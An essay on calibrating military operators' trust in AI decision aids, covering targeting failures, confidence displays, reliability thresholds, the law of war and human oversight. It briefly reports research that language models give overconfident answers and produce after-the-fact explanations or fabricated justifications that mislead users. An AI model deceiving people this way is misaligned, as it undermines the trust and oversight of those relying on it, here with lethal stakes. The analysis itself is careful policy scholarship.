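The officials who received the report seem not to have known at first that a chatbot had helped to write it. As far as they knew, they were trusting a colleague, so they could neither trust the chatbot too much nor match their trust to its record. Because the report used the standard format, the chatbot's conclusion benefited from a reputation that human analysts had earned. Readers can trust the analysts' work and the chatbot's to different degrees only if the report says which parts came from each. Several officials told CNN that there was no single set of standards for verifying what these systems produce.

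The outcome was also in one sense a success, because somebody checked the wrong advice and the military rejected it before anyone boarded the ship. We cannot tell from this case whether such checks usually work or whether chatbots make intelligence worse on the whole. Nobody outside the military knows how many reports written with AI have circulated or how many false ones went unnoticed, and human analysts have also produced false reports about weapons programmes.

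### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

Commentators have often cited the strike on the school in Minab as an example of blind trust in AI, although nobody has established that an AI system proposed the target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. CNN's sources said the outdated intelligence came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Military Times, officials had still not said whether a person had verified the target.

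Without that answer, the strike can't be used to compare the two kinds of trust. If staff accepted a target from Maven because they expected it to have caught any outdated record, they had something like performance trust. If they took the site from an old database and never consulted an AI system, this kind of failure long predates AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he also said targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. A shortage of people who know how to check a target would make errors from any source harder to catch.

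Leaders can also rely on a system too much when its outputs are correct. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that, according to former officials, the AI systems in the war largely did what their programmers intended. Steven Feldstein, who has questioned how the Pentagon verifies its strikes, told O'Connor that the targeting systems serve mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for progress towards victory. If he is right, their trust lacked functional specificity. They may have had good reason to trust the software to find targets, but its record at that task was not evidence that destroying those targets would win the war.

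## What brings trust closer to reliability

A warning on the screen that Link 16 was down would have helped the Gettysburg's crew more than general advice to trust their equipment less. General advice can make results worse. The earlier vehicle aid, for example, is right in 90 percent of cases by day and 60 percent at night. An operator who trusts it at 81 percent at all hours always follows it and gets 81 percent of cases right. If a briefing on automation bias lowers his trust by ten points, he will trust the aid less than his own judgment, stop following it even by day, and drop to the 75 percent he gets right on his own.

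He needs better resolution, so that he doubts the aid at night and still follows it by day. Researchers have tested several ways to achieve this, mostly on civilians.

### Showing the aid's confidence in each case

Displaying the aid's confidence in each answer can show an operator which answers to doubt, provided that confidence is lower where the aid is wrong more often.

In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a display of an automated aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. The aid, a neural network, helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw its current confidence and how that confidence had changed over time. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) calls this format a "confidence trend display". The pilots with the display had fewer stalls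 caused by ice, more often reversed their first response when it did not work, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

Better-calibrated trust does not always lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped civilians calibrate their trust in a model but did not make the decisions they made with it more accurate. They suggest that, for accuracy to improve, the person must also know something the model does not. For example, an analyst who sees "55 percent" beside a grey smudge gains little if she can interpret the smudge no better than the software can.

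People also misread percentages. *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a War on the Rocks commentary by a military pilot and a data engineer, gives an example but no experimental data. A soldier's drone finds three men, and the software gives a 59 percent chance that they are hostile. One soldier may treat this as a coin toss and another as a near certainty. If the men turn out to be harmless, the second soldier may conclude that the software is broken. But if its confidence is calibrated, about 41 of every 100 groups it rates 59 percent likely to be hostile will be harmless.

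The soldier can use the 59 percent as a starting point for a second look. Suppose the drone flies closer, and this second look is right nine times in ten for hostile and harmless groups alike, independently of the first. A "hostile" result would raise the probability to 93 percent, and a "harmless" one would lower it to 14 percent. The two writers propose teaching soldiers basic statistics and giving each unit an "application translator", an officer or non-commissioned officer who understands the software.

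A single percentage also doesn't show why a system is uncertain. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposes breaking uncertainty down by source and by kind, such as incomplete, inconsistent or imprecise information. An officer who sees only "70 percent" doesn't know what to check, but if she learns that two sensors disagree, she can send a third. This is only a proposal, and reading a crowded display could take her more time than it saves.

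### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Confidence figures can do harm if they are wrong, as they were in the Air Force's test of its target-recognition program. If the vehicle aid displayed 90 percent confidence both day and night, an operator who believed the display would have no reason to stop following the aid at night.

Language models can state their confidence in words or as a percentage, but that statement may also be wrong. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in their answers to very difficult academic questions. Most of the models in the first round got fewer than one question in ten right, yet they were usually confident, with calibration errors above 70 percentage points. The researchers had kept only questions that earlier models failed, so the gap between confidence and accuracy would probably be smaller in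 ordinary staff work.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this overconfidence to how models are scored. Most tests give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty.

The wording of an answer also affects how much people trust it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence helped people judge its accuracy and tell right answers from wrong ones.

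These were civilians answering general questions, and the models have since been replaced by much more capable ones. A newer model that answers more questions correctly may still be overconfident about the rest. Before displaying a model's stated confidence to anyone, a staff would have to compare it with the model's results on the staff's own kind of work.

### Training with failures

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people check an aid more if they have seen it fail during training. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers measured checking directly by recording how much of the available information each person looked up to verify the aid's diagnoses. Participants who had seen rare failures in training checked more. Participants who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to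 have checked little.

This is a small civilian experiment. More checking also does not necessarily mean better resolution, because an operator who learns only that the aid can fail may check everything a little more, day and night. To learn where the vehicle aid fails, a trainee would need to see it identify the same lorry correctly at noon and wrongly at midnight, and work through enough similar pairs to recognise the pattern.

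Trainers have to insert examples of an aid's errors deliberately, because few will occur by chance. If an aid errs once in 100 cases, an exercise with 200 cases will contain about two errors. But if trainers insert 20 more, a trainee may conclude that the aid is wrong about one time in ten, so trainers also have to tell trainees how often each kind of error occurs in actual use. Even then, they can't include decoys that the enemy hasn't used yet.

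Exercises made up only of failures may also teach people to treat everything unexpected as a fault. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, published by War on the Rocks, a test pilot describes having this instinct while supervising an autonomous combat aircraft, although its unexpected behaviour could be correct. The pilot wants the Air Force to publish an "agent manual" that would rate risk by how hard a task is for the machine, express that risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare. Training on this basis would need to include surprising successes as well as failures.

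CSET proposes that operators of decision aids in lethal operations pass an examination on them, and that units renew their certification regularly. Operators also need to know how to do the job without the aid so they can notice its mistakes. Wanda Jones-Heath, the Department of the Air Force's principal cyber adviser, said in October 2026 that cyber personnel must keep practising their skills without AI, according to MeriTalk's *DAF Cyber Adviser*.

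### Explanations

An explanation should help a user find out whether an answer is right. If a detector highlights the part of an image that led it to report a tank, an analyst can check whether that part shows a gun barrel or a branch.

The evidence on what brings trust closer to reliability is mixed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easier to check. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they stood to earn more for a correct answer.

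Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Like Dzindolet's students, people who got explanations were more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

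The effort of checking may again explain the difference, since a route through a maze is easier to verify than an argument about a law-school question. This suggests that explanations from military aids will work better for identifications than for plans or estimates of enemy intent, although none of these experiments tested soldiers on such tasks.

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) note in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* that language models often produce explanations after the fact that do not match how they reached the answer. CSET warns that the models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. An analyst is better off with a link to the intercept on which the model based its claim than with the model's explanation, because she can read the intercept herself and will find out at once if it does not exist.

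### Judging before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing functions* are prompts that interrupt a quick, intuitive decision. Marusich and colleagues list three: asking the user to decide before seeing the recommendation, delaying the recommendation, and showing it only on request.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three such designs with two kinds of simple explanation in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 civilian participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with the explanations alone, but gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs most helped people who enjoy demanding thought, who may need the help least. Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment on a visual search task resembling medical screening, in which people missed fewer targets when they saw the computer's marks only after searching the image themselves.

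An operator who makes her own judgement first also learns whether the aid agrees with her. The table shows how useful this is with the vehicle aid, assuming each case is a yes-or-no question and the operator's errors are independent of the aid's.

| | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and aid agree | 70% of cases; the shared answer is right in 96% of them | 55% of cases; the shared answer is right in 82% of them |
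| Operator and aid disagree | 30% of cases; the aid is right in 75% of them | 45% of cases; the aid is right in 33% of them |

By day, the cases where the operator and the aid disagree make up 30 percent of the total but contain three-quarters of the aid's errors. An operator who can send a drone for a second look should use it on those cases. If she has no drone, she should side with the aid by day and with herself at night. None of this works if she sees the aid's answer before forming her own and is influenced by it. It also works less well when she and the aid tend to make the same mistakes.

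The main drawback of requiring an unaided first judgement is the time it takes. If an analyst needs three minutes per image, judging 400 images a day would take 20 hours. Restricting the rule to the 20 images that might lead to a strike would cut this to an hour. When a drone will arrive in seconds, a separate first judgement may be impossible. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) quotes Michael Hiatt of the defence company Epirus, who argues that trust is crucial when a crew has only seconds to respond to an attack by many drones. In such cases, operators have to form their trust beforehand, from tests and records.

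Marusich and colleagues also propose asking users how confident they are both before and after they see the AI's output. If an officer's confidence rises from 60 to 95 percent after she reads the output of an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, she would have a sign that she trusts it too much. But a commander who has to fill in two ratings for every decision will probably soon enter the same number each time.

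### Records of performance by condition

A card stating the aid's accuracy by day and at night would save the vehicle operator from having to discover the difference himself. Steinmetz and colleagues developed a format for such information, the *Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, at two American nuclear-weapons laboratories and a university. It grades an AI system for a particular task from level 1 to 4 on performance characterisation, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability.

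The grade for performance characterisation depends on how well people know a system's performance, not on how good that performance is. At level 1, nobody knows it. Level 2 requires a result on at least one similar task. Level 3 requires systematic tests on the task itself and an estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires the developers to have measured how well users do their own work with the system. A night detector that was right 60 percent of the time in careful tests can therefore get a higher grade than one whose vendor advertises 95 percent on different images. This helps calibration because the operator of the first detector knows what to expect.

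The planning software in the Nellis trial, for example, scored 97 percent for viability on data its vendor had prepared. For a headquarters with unprepared data, this is at best a result on a similar task, which would suggest level 2. One operator apparently rated the software less highly than the score does. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* quotes the operator calling the software's plans an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

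Steinmetz and colleagues applied the model to two combinations of system and task. These applications show how to use the format but do not establish that people who read the grades rely on a system more sensibly. An officer may read "level 3" as a mark of quality, much as the West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as extensively tested.

A unit can keep its own record of an aid's accuracy, but the estimate will be imprecise at first. If the vehicle aid is right in 18 of 30 night cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 75 percent. That is only weak evidence that an operator who is right in 75 percent of cases should work alone at night. With 72 right answers in 120 cases, the interval narrows to about 51 to 68 percent, and the operator should clearly work alone. Units that use the same version of the software in similar conditions could reach this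 precision sooner by combining their records.

CSET proposes that each unit appoint a Responsible AI Officer, who would document software flaws and user errors and report incidents to a higher authority. The proposal is modeled on the mishap reporting that the armed services already do. CSET also wants units to share performance data with analysts and developers.

Incident reports can reveal a kind of error that no single operator would see often enough to recognise. But they are a poor measure of reliability unless officers also record how often people used the aid. The most careful unit will discover the most errors and may look as though it has the worst software. If reporting an error can harm an operator's career, the reports will make the aid look more reliable than it is.

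### Estimating trust during use

An aid's record describes its past reliability, but reliability can change within an hour, and trust tends to lag behind. According to Marusich and colleagues, people who use an aid of constant reliability adjust their trust less and less over time, so the lag may grow with experience. An operator who has used a stable aid for months may therefore react slowly when jamming starts. Some researchers want software to detect this and warn the operator.

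Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada (2020) tested cues for correcting over-trust with 116 civilians who inspected roads for potholes in a drone simulation. The weather affected the reliability of the automatic inspection, and participants could switch to manual inspection. The system displayed a cue when it detected that a participant was treating the automation as better than themselves when it was worse. Taylor reports that each of the four kinds of cue improved calibration compared with no cue.

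By the same rule, the vehicle operator would get a warning only at night, when his trust leads him to the wrong choice. Limiting warnings to such cases keeps them rare enough for people to notice. But the software needs a measure of the aid's reliability at that moment. Okamura and Yamada set the reliability themselves, which nobody can do in the field.

Taylor describes a virtual-reality dogfight in which software flies the aircraft and the pilot can take over. The software company SoarTech showed pilots an indicator of whether the aircraft was on the offensive or defensive, and an estimate of its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The estimate was hard to calculate and would help only if it was reliable. The software also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers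 had to slow the display so people could follow it. These were early reactions, and Taylor gives no figures on whether the pilots' trust matched the software's performance.

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a similar loop around a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions. The system calculates one score for the user's trust and another for the chatbot's trustworthiness, each between 0 and 1. If the user's score exceeds the chatbot's by more than a set threshold, the system reports over-trust and intervenes. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, it would intervene if the user's score were 0.8 and the chatbot's 0.6.

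Fifteen sessions with 144 recorded steps revealed three faults in the design. The chatbot's score started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. Setting stricter thresholds for riskier contexts did not make interventions track the risk. And the system responded to over-trust with explanations, although correcting the answer had narrowed the gap all six times it was done. The scores have two other weaknesses: an observer rated the events that determined the chatbot's score, and the user's score depended mostly on which answers they accepted, not on whether they had checked them. A commander would have reason to doubt any warning based on such scores.

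### More trust or better-calibrated trust

In September 2026 the US Air Force's discussion of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, was largely about getting people to trust them. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. At the Air Force's main annual conference that month, Hiatt, speaking for a company that makes counter-drone weapons, talked about "building that trust" so that airmen would use such weapons. He expects that people will eventually start the process and then leave the machine to run it.

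Cropsey, by then a lieutenant general, set a similar goal on a panel recorded in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, where he described his five-year vision as "creating high trust human machine teams". Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July that simulations and exercises would be key to increasing operators' trust in uncrewed combat aircraft (Stassis (2026), *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

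Raising trust is a sensible aim if airmen reject systems that outperform them, but none of these statements includes evidence that such rejection is the main problem. Exercises could either raise trust or calibrate it. An exercise that shows only successful flights will raise trust whatever the aircraft's reliability, while one that also shows where the software fails should lower trust in those conditions. Taylor points out that calibration sometimes requires telling users to trust a system less, which would count as a setback if the Air Force measured progress only by rising trust.

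The Air Force's plans come closer to calibrated trust than its public language suggests. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, has an implementation plan dated 1 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, the command will enter every use of AI in a registry and create a mechanism for capturing lessons learned, and its documents call for metrics of trustworthiness. If those metrics include error rates for each use and condition, and reach the people who operate the systems, airmen will be able to match their trust to the systems' measured reliability. But the command will not create the lessons-learned mechanism until the last of four phases, and the first phase alone will take about six months.

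Offices within the Pentagon may also mean different things by trust. One commentator in War on the Rocks predicts that lawyers and compliance officers would define it in terms of explainability and human supervision, and thinks this would do more to ensure that someone takes the blame than to help win wars. Whether or not that is right, a force could fully meet such a definition without knowing how often its software is wrong.

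The Army's cyber command uses AI agents to help defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people check the agents' work daily, retrain them where necessary and gradually let them do more if they perform well (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)). For now a person remains involved in all of it. The command thus ties its reliance on the agents to their demonstrated performance on each task, and doesn't need each soldier to have the right attitude toward them. Whether this works depends on how many cases the command reviews before it removes a check, and whether it restores the check after an update.

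## What level of reliability to require instead

A command that gives its software a larger role as performance improves has to decide what level of reliability to require. It cannot wait for perfection, because no target detector is perfect and no test could prove that one was. It could instead set the level by weighing the harm of a wrongful strike against the harm of sparing a real threat, or require the software to do at least as well as the people it assists. The law of war provides a third standard, since it judges commanders by the care they took, not by whether they made a mistake.

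### Weighing a wrongful strike against a missed threat

Suppose an aid identifies a vehicle as hostile, and the probability that it is right is *p*. Call the cost of a wrongful strike C1 and the cost of sparing a real threat C2. If the officer strikes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1, because the strike is wrongful only if the vehicle is harmless. If she holds fire, it is *p* × C2. Striking has the lower expected cost only if

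*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

| Cost of a wrongful strike, compared with sparing a threat | Probability needed to strike |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% |
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 100 times | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |

No finite ratio, including those in the table, gives a threshold of 100 percent. An officer who would strike only if the aid could not be wrong is treating a wrongful strike as infinitely worse than letting an attacker through.

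Reliability should be measured by the share of "hostile" identifications that are correct in the conditions where the aid is used. In the earlier example with 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles, that share was 28 percent. Among alerts confirmed by a second, independent sensor, it was 88 percent, still below the required 91 percent. Confirmation by a third sensor would raise it to 99 percent. However, even unconfirmed alerts are reliable enough for deciding where to send a drone, because a wasted flight does little harm. The level of reliability to require therefore depends on how the aid is used.

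The formula covers only two choices, striking and holding fire, but the officer can often look again. Suppose the identification is 80 percent likely to be right and a wrongful strike does ten times the harm of sparing a threat (C2). Striking at once has an expected harm of 2 C2, and holding fire has one of 0.8 C2. If a second look is right nine times in ten and she follows its result, the expected harm falls to 0.28 C2. Looking again is therefore worthwhile as long as the harm from the delay is less than about half of C2.

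A second look can also correct a mistaken idea of what makes someone hostile. Military Times reports that in 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software that reported machine-gun fire would have been correct even though the men were not a threat.

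### Who sets the costs

An operator with four minutes to decide is badly placed to judge how much worse a wrongful strike would be than a missed threat. Her commanders can make that judgment before an operation, and political leaders should have a say because the consequences reach beyond the battlefield. Steven Feldstein told Congress in September 2026 that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within limits that people have set. A software developer can also set the ratio without anyone noticing. If a program recommends a strike whenever its confidence exceeds 80 percent, and its confidence is calibrated, the default treats a wrongful strike as four times as bad as a missed threat.

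Many people will object to putting civilian deaths into such a formula. There is no agreed unit for comparing a dead family with an enemy launcher that escapes, and the officers who choose the numbers would not be the ones killed if the identification were wrong. They also have a reason to give more weight to the danger to their own soldiers.

But any rule about when to strike implies some ratio, even if nobody writes it down. Writing it down lets lawyers, allies and the public argue about it. The more serious problem is that the formula allows any harm if the benefit is large enough. If sparing a threat were judged 20 times as bad as a wrongful strike, the formula would permit strikes on vehicles that were only 5 percent likely to be hostile, so about 19 in every 20 strikes could hit harmless people. It is safer to use the harm of civilian deaths only to raise the threshold above what the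 law requires.

### As good as the people it assists

Comparing software with human planners avoids putting a price on lives. The trial at Nellis is weaker evidence that software easily passes this test than it appears. The best tool's plans were viable 97 percent of the time, against 48 percent for the human planners, but six companies and one Air Force team took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, gives no scores for the other tools. Picking the best of seven inflates a score. If all seven tools had really been 85 percent reliable and each had produced 30 plans, the best would on average have scored about 93 percent by luck alone.

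The human planners also worked under a handicap. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trial, described the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The planners had an hour for problems that spanned air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum, although most had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress.

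The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. But the people forgot or misremembered parts of it, and the best tool worked from data its vendor had prepared. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The human baseline also changed from one trial to the next. In an earlier trial in the same series, software produced ten plans in eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude said afterwards that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The Pentagon nevertheless described the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both statements can be true if many of the human plans were unworkable too. Only 70 percent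 of one tool's recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

Claude called the software's errors subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The simulation at Nellis could not fully represent weather, so the organisers had to add its effects by hand. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had solved this problem.

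Software can also produce fewer bad plans than people do and still cause more harm, if its errors are harder to spot. Suppose planners produce 52 unworkable plans in 100, but the faults are so plain that a reviewer catches 45 of them and seven get through. If a tool produces only 30 unworkable plans but the reviewer catches half, 15 get through. Errors are even harder to catch when a tool produces a large number of plans. In the earlier trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and no staff could read that many closely.

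A fairer test would compare experienced staff using the software with equally experienced staff working without it, on the same problems and after their usual checks. The first group would have to outperform the second by enough to justify the cost and the new risks. The Nellis figures don't show whether it would.

### Feasible precautions and reasonable judgement

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The law of war does not require them to be free from error. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. When Britain ratified the protocol, it took "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible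 precautions.

Courts judge a commander on the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge, since he could honestly have concluded from what he knew that the destruction was necessary.

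Under this standard, a strike can be unlawful if nobody tried to verify the target, even if it hits the right building, and a strike on the wrong building can be lawful. What counts as feasible also changes with technology. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, reports that targeting experts have suggested software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. The school in Minab, for example, had its own website. Once such a check takes seconds, a military staff will find it much harder to argue that the check was not feasible.

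American policy on weapons also accepts some risk of error. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers both weapons that select their own targets and weapons whose targets an operator selects. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, it requires plans to establish reliability to "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". This standard resembles the cost threshold but has no numbers. The glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels", not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

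The directive gives no error rate, although it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that it is unclear what level is appropriate and who will decide, and the Arms Control Association also notes that the directive does not explain the phrase.

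For decision aids, the directive's scope is a bigger problem, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. The directive covers an aid that is part of a weapon and points out possible targets to the operator, but apparently not a separate intelligence platform, even if the platform's output leads to a strike within minutes.

Targeting doctrine partly fills this gap. NDTV reports that a revision approved in April 2026 warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The revision also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

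### RUSI's answer

In their paper for RUSI, Balis and O'Neill ask how much trust is enough. They warn against setting an "impossibly high" bar for technology, since commanders have trusted fallible humans for millennia. They don't specify a minimum reliability. In their view, the risk that a force tolerates from a person or a machine expresses its trust, so the right amount of trust depends on how much risk the force is willing to take.

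This explains why there is no universal figure, but it nearly equates tolerating risk with trust. A crew under missile attack may tolerate a great deal of risk by following software it distrusts, because it has nothing better.

Balis and O'Neill want forces that have adopted a system to avoid "trust and forget", in which people approve it once and stop questioning it. They suggest "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the ongoing checks that keep an aircraft fit to fly. Software could also monitor itself and alert the operator when its inputs begin to differ from earlier inputs. Such an alert would help the operator of the vehicle aid at nightfall, but a decoy that looks like an ordinary tank would not trigger it.

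They also limit how much compromise is acceptable, because they treat overall trust as the product of trust at their five "trust points". If trust in the data is zero, for example, overall trust is zero. By this reasoning, a staff that knows its target database is years out of date should not trust recommendations based on it, however good the model is.

### One model, many headquarters

An error rate that is acceptable for people may not be acceptable for software, because machine errors cluster. Suppose that 50 brigades each make 1,000 identifications and that 2 percent of the total are wrong. If the errors are independent, each brigade will usually make between 12 and 28 of them. A shared model could have the same average error rate but make all its errors in one brigade's area, where it mistakes every local lorry for a launcher. That brigade would attack lorries while the other 49 reported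 no errors.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Lavender made errors up to 10 percent of the time. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 recommendations would be wrong. Keating also cites Bloomberg's report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, so a staff that discovered a recurring fault that evening would have been too late to prevent any of those strikes.

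One correction to shared software can reach every headquarters overnight, much faster than anyone could retrain a thousand officers, but somebody must first find the fault. Military Times reports that a review by the Pentagon's inspector general, released in May 2026, found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on preventing civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for data on such harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told Congress that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting. While that ability remains limited, a shared model should have to meet a stricter standard than a single analyst, or a force should introduce it in a few units first.

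### Excuses for avoidable harm

A human baseline can also allow mistakes that a staff could easily prevent. Suppose analysts misidentify ten buildings in 100, an aid misidentifies eight, and the aid combined with a fresh satellite image misidentifies two. The aid alone beats the human baseline, but a staff that relied on it without ordering the image would make six avoidable errors. The duty to take feasible precautions addresses these errors because under it the staff is judged against what it could have done. The human baseline is therefore a useful minimum, but meeting it does not make a strike acceptable.

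"No system is perfect" is also a poor reason to field a particular system, because it is true of every system. An official who gives this reason should have to say how often the system errs, under what conditions, and how well the alternative would perform.

Those who want faster fielding reply that people also die because of delays, and sometimes they are right. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk. The memo does not cover decision aids, and its reasoning suits a base under drone attack, where doing nothing leaves troops exposed, much better than a list of buildings that a staff could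 strike next week. A time limit is a sensible safeguard as long as the approval lapses when nobody has collected the missing evidence.

### Approval at speed

All three standards are easier to defend if a person can catch the aid's errors before anything irreversible happens. Witnesses questioned whether people can do this at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's September 2026 congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Keating cites +972's report that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the Gaza war.

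If approval is nominal, the operator prevents almost none of the aid's errors, so the aid's own alerts have to meet the threshold for a strike. Alerts that are right 88 percent of the time would fall short of the 91 percent threshold. If an operator could reject half of the wrong alerts without rejecting any right ones, about 94 percent of the approved alerts would be right, which is enough to meet it. A force can measure what share of the wrong alerts its operators catch. Mysyshyn wants tests to use realistic time pressure and to examine whether operators can interrupt the system. Testers could mix known errors into such an exercise and count how many the operators reject.

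The Department of Defense requires senior review for many autonomous weapons but exempts those for which an operator selects the targets. A system whose operator approves every target it recommends can therefore avoid review while working much like one that would need it. It would make more sense to classify such a system by what its operators do at the speed of real operations.

### When to refuse

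A staff should refuse to base strikes on an aid if its alerts fall short of the threshold and there is no time or means to check them. The staff can still use the aid to direct drones or cameras. Anthropic similarly distinguished between uses. NDTV reports that the company provided AI tools that US forces used in the Iran operations, but insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

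Refusal is also right if nobody has measured the aid's reliability in conditions like the present ones and a mistake could kill civilians. The commander then has no probability to compare with the threshold, and a vendor's average from another country is not a substitute. The exception is an emergency, such as a missile approaching a crowded base, in which holding fire would probably be worse and no better information is available.

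Some systems should be refused however accurate they are. Mysyshyn told Congress that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct that assumption. Such a system could identify everyone with those traits without error, and every strike based only on that identification would still be wrongful.

Under the directive, senior officials review autonomous weapons, and a system must not be developed or fielded if they withhold approval. However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and a decision aid that is not part of a weapon does not have to undergo it.
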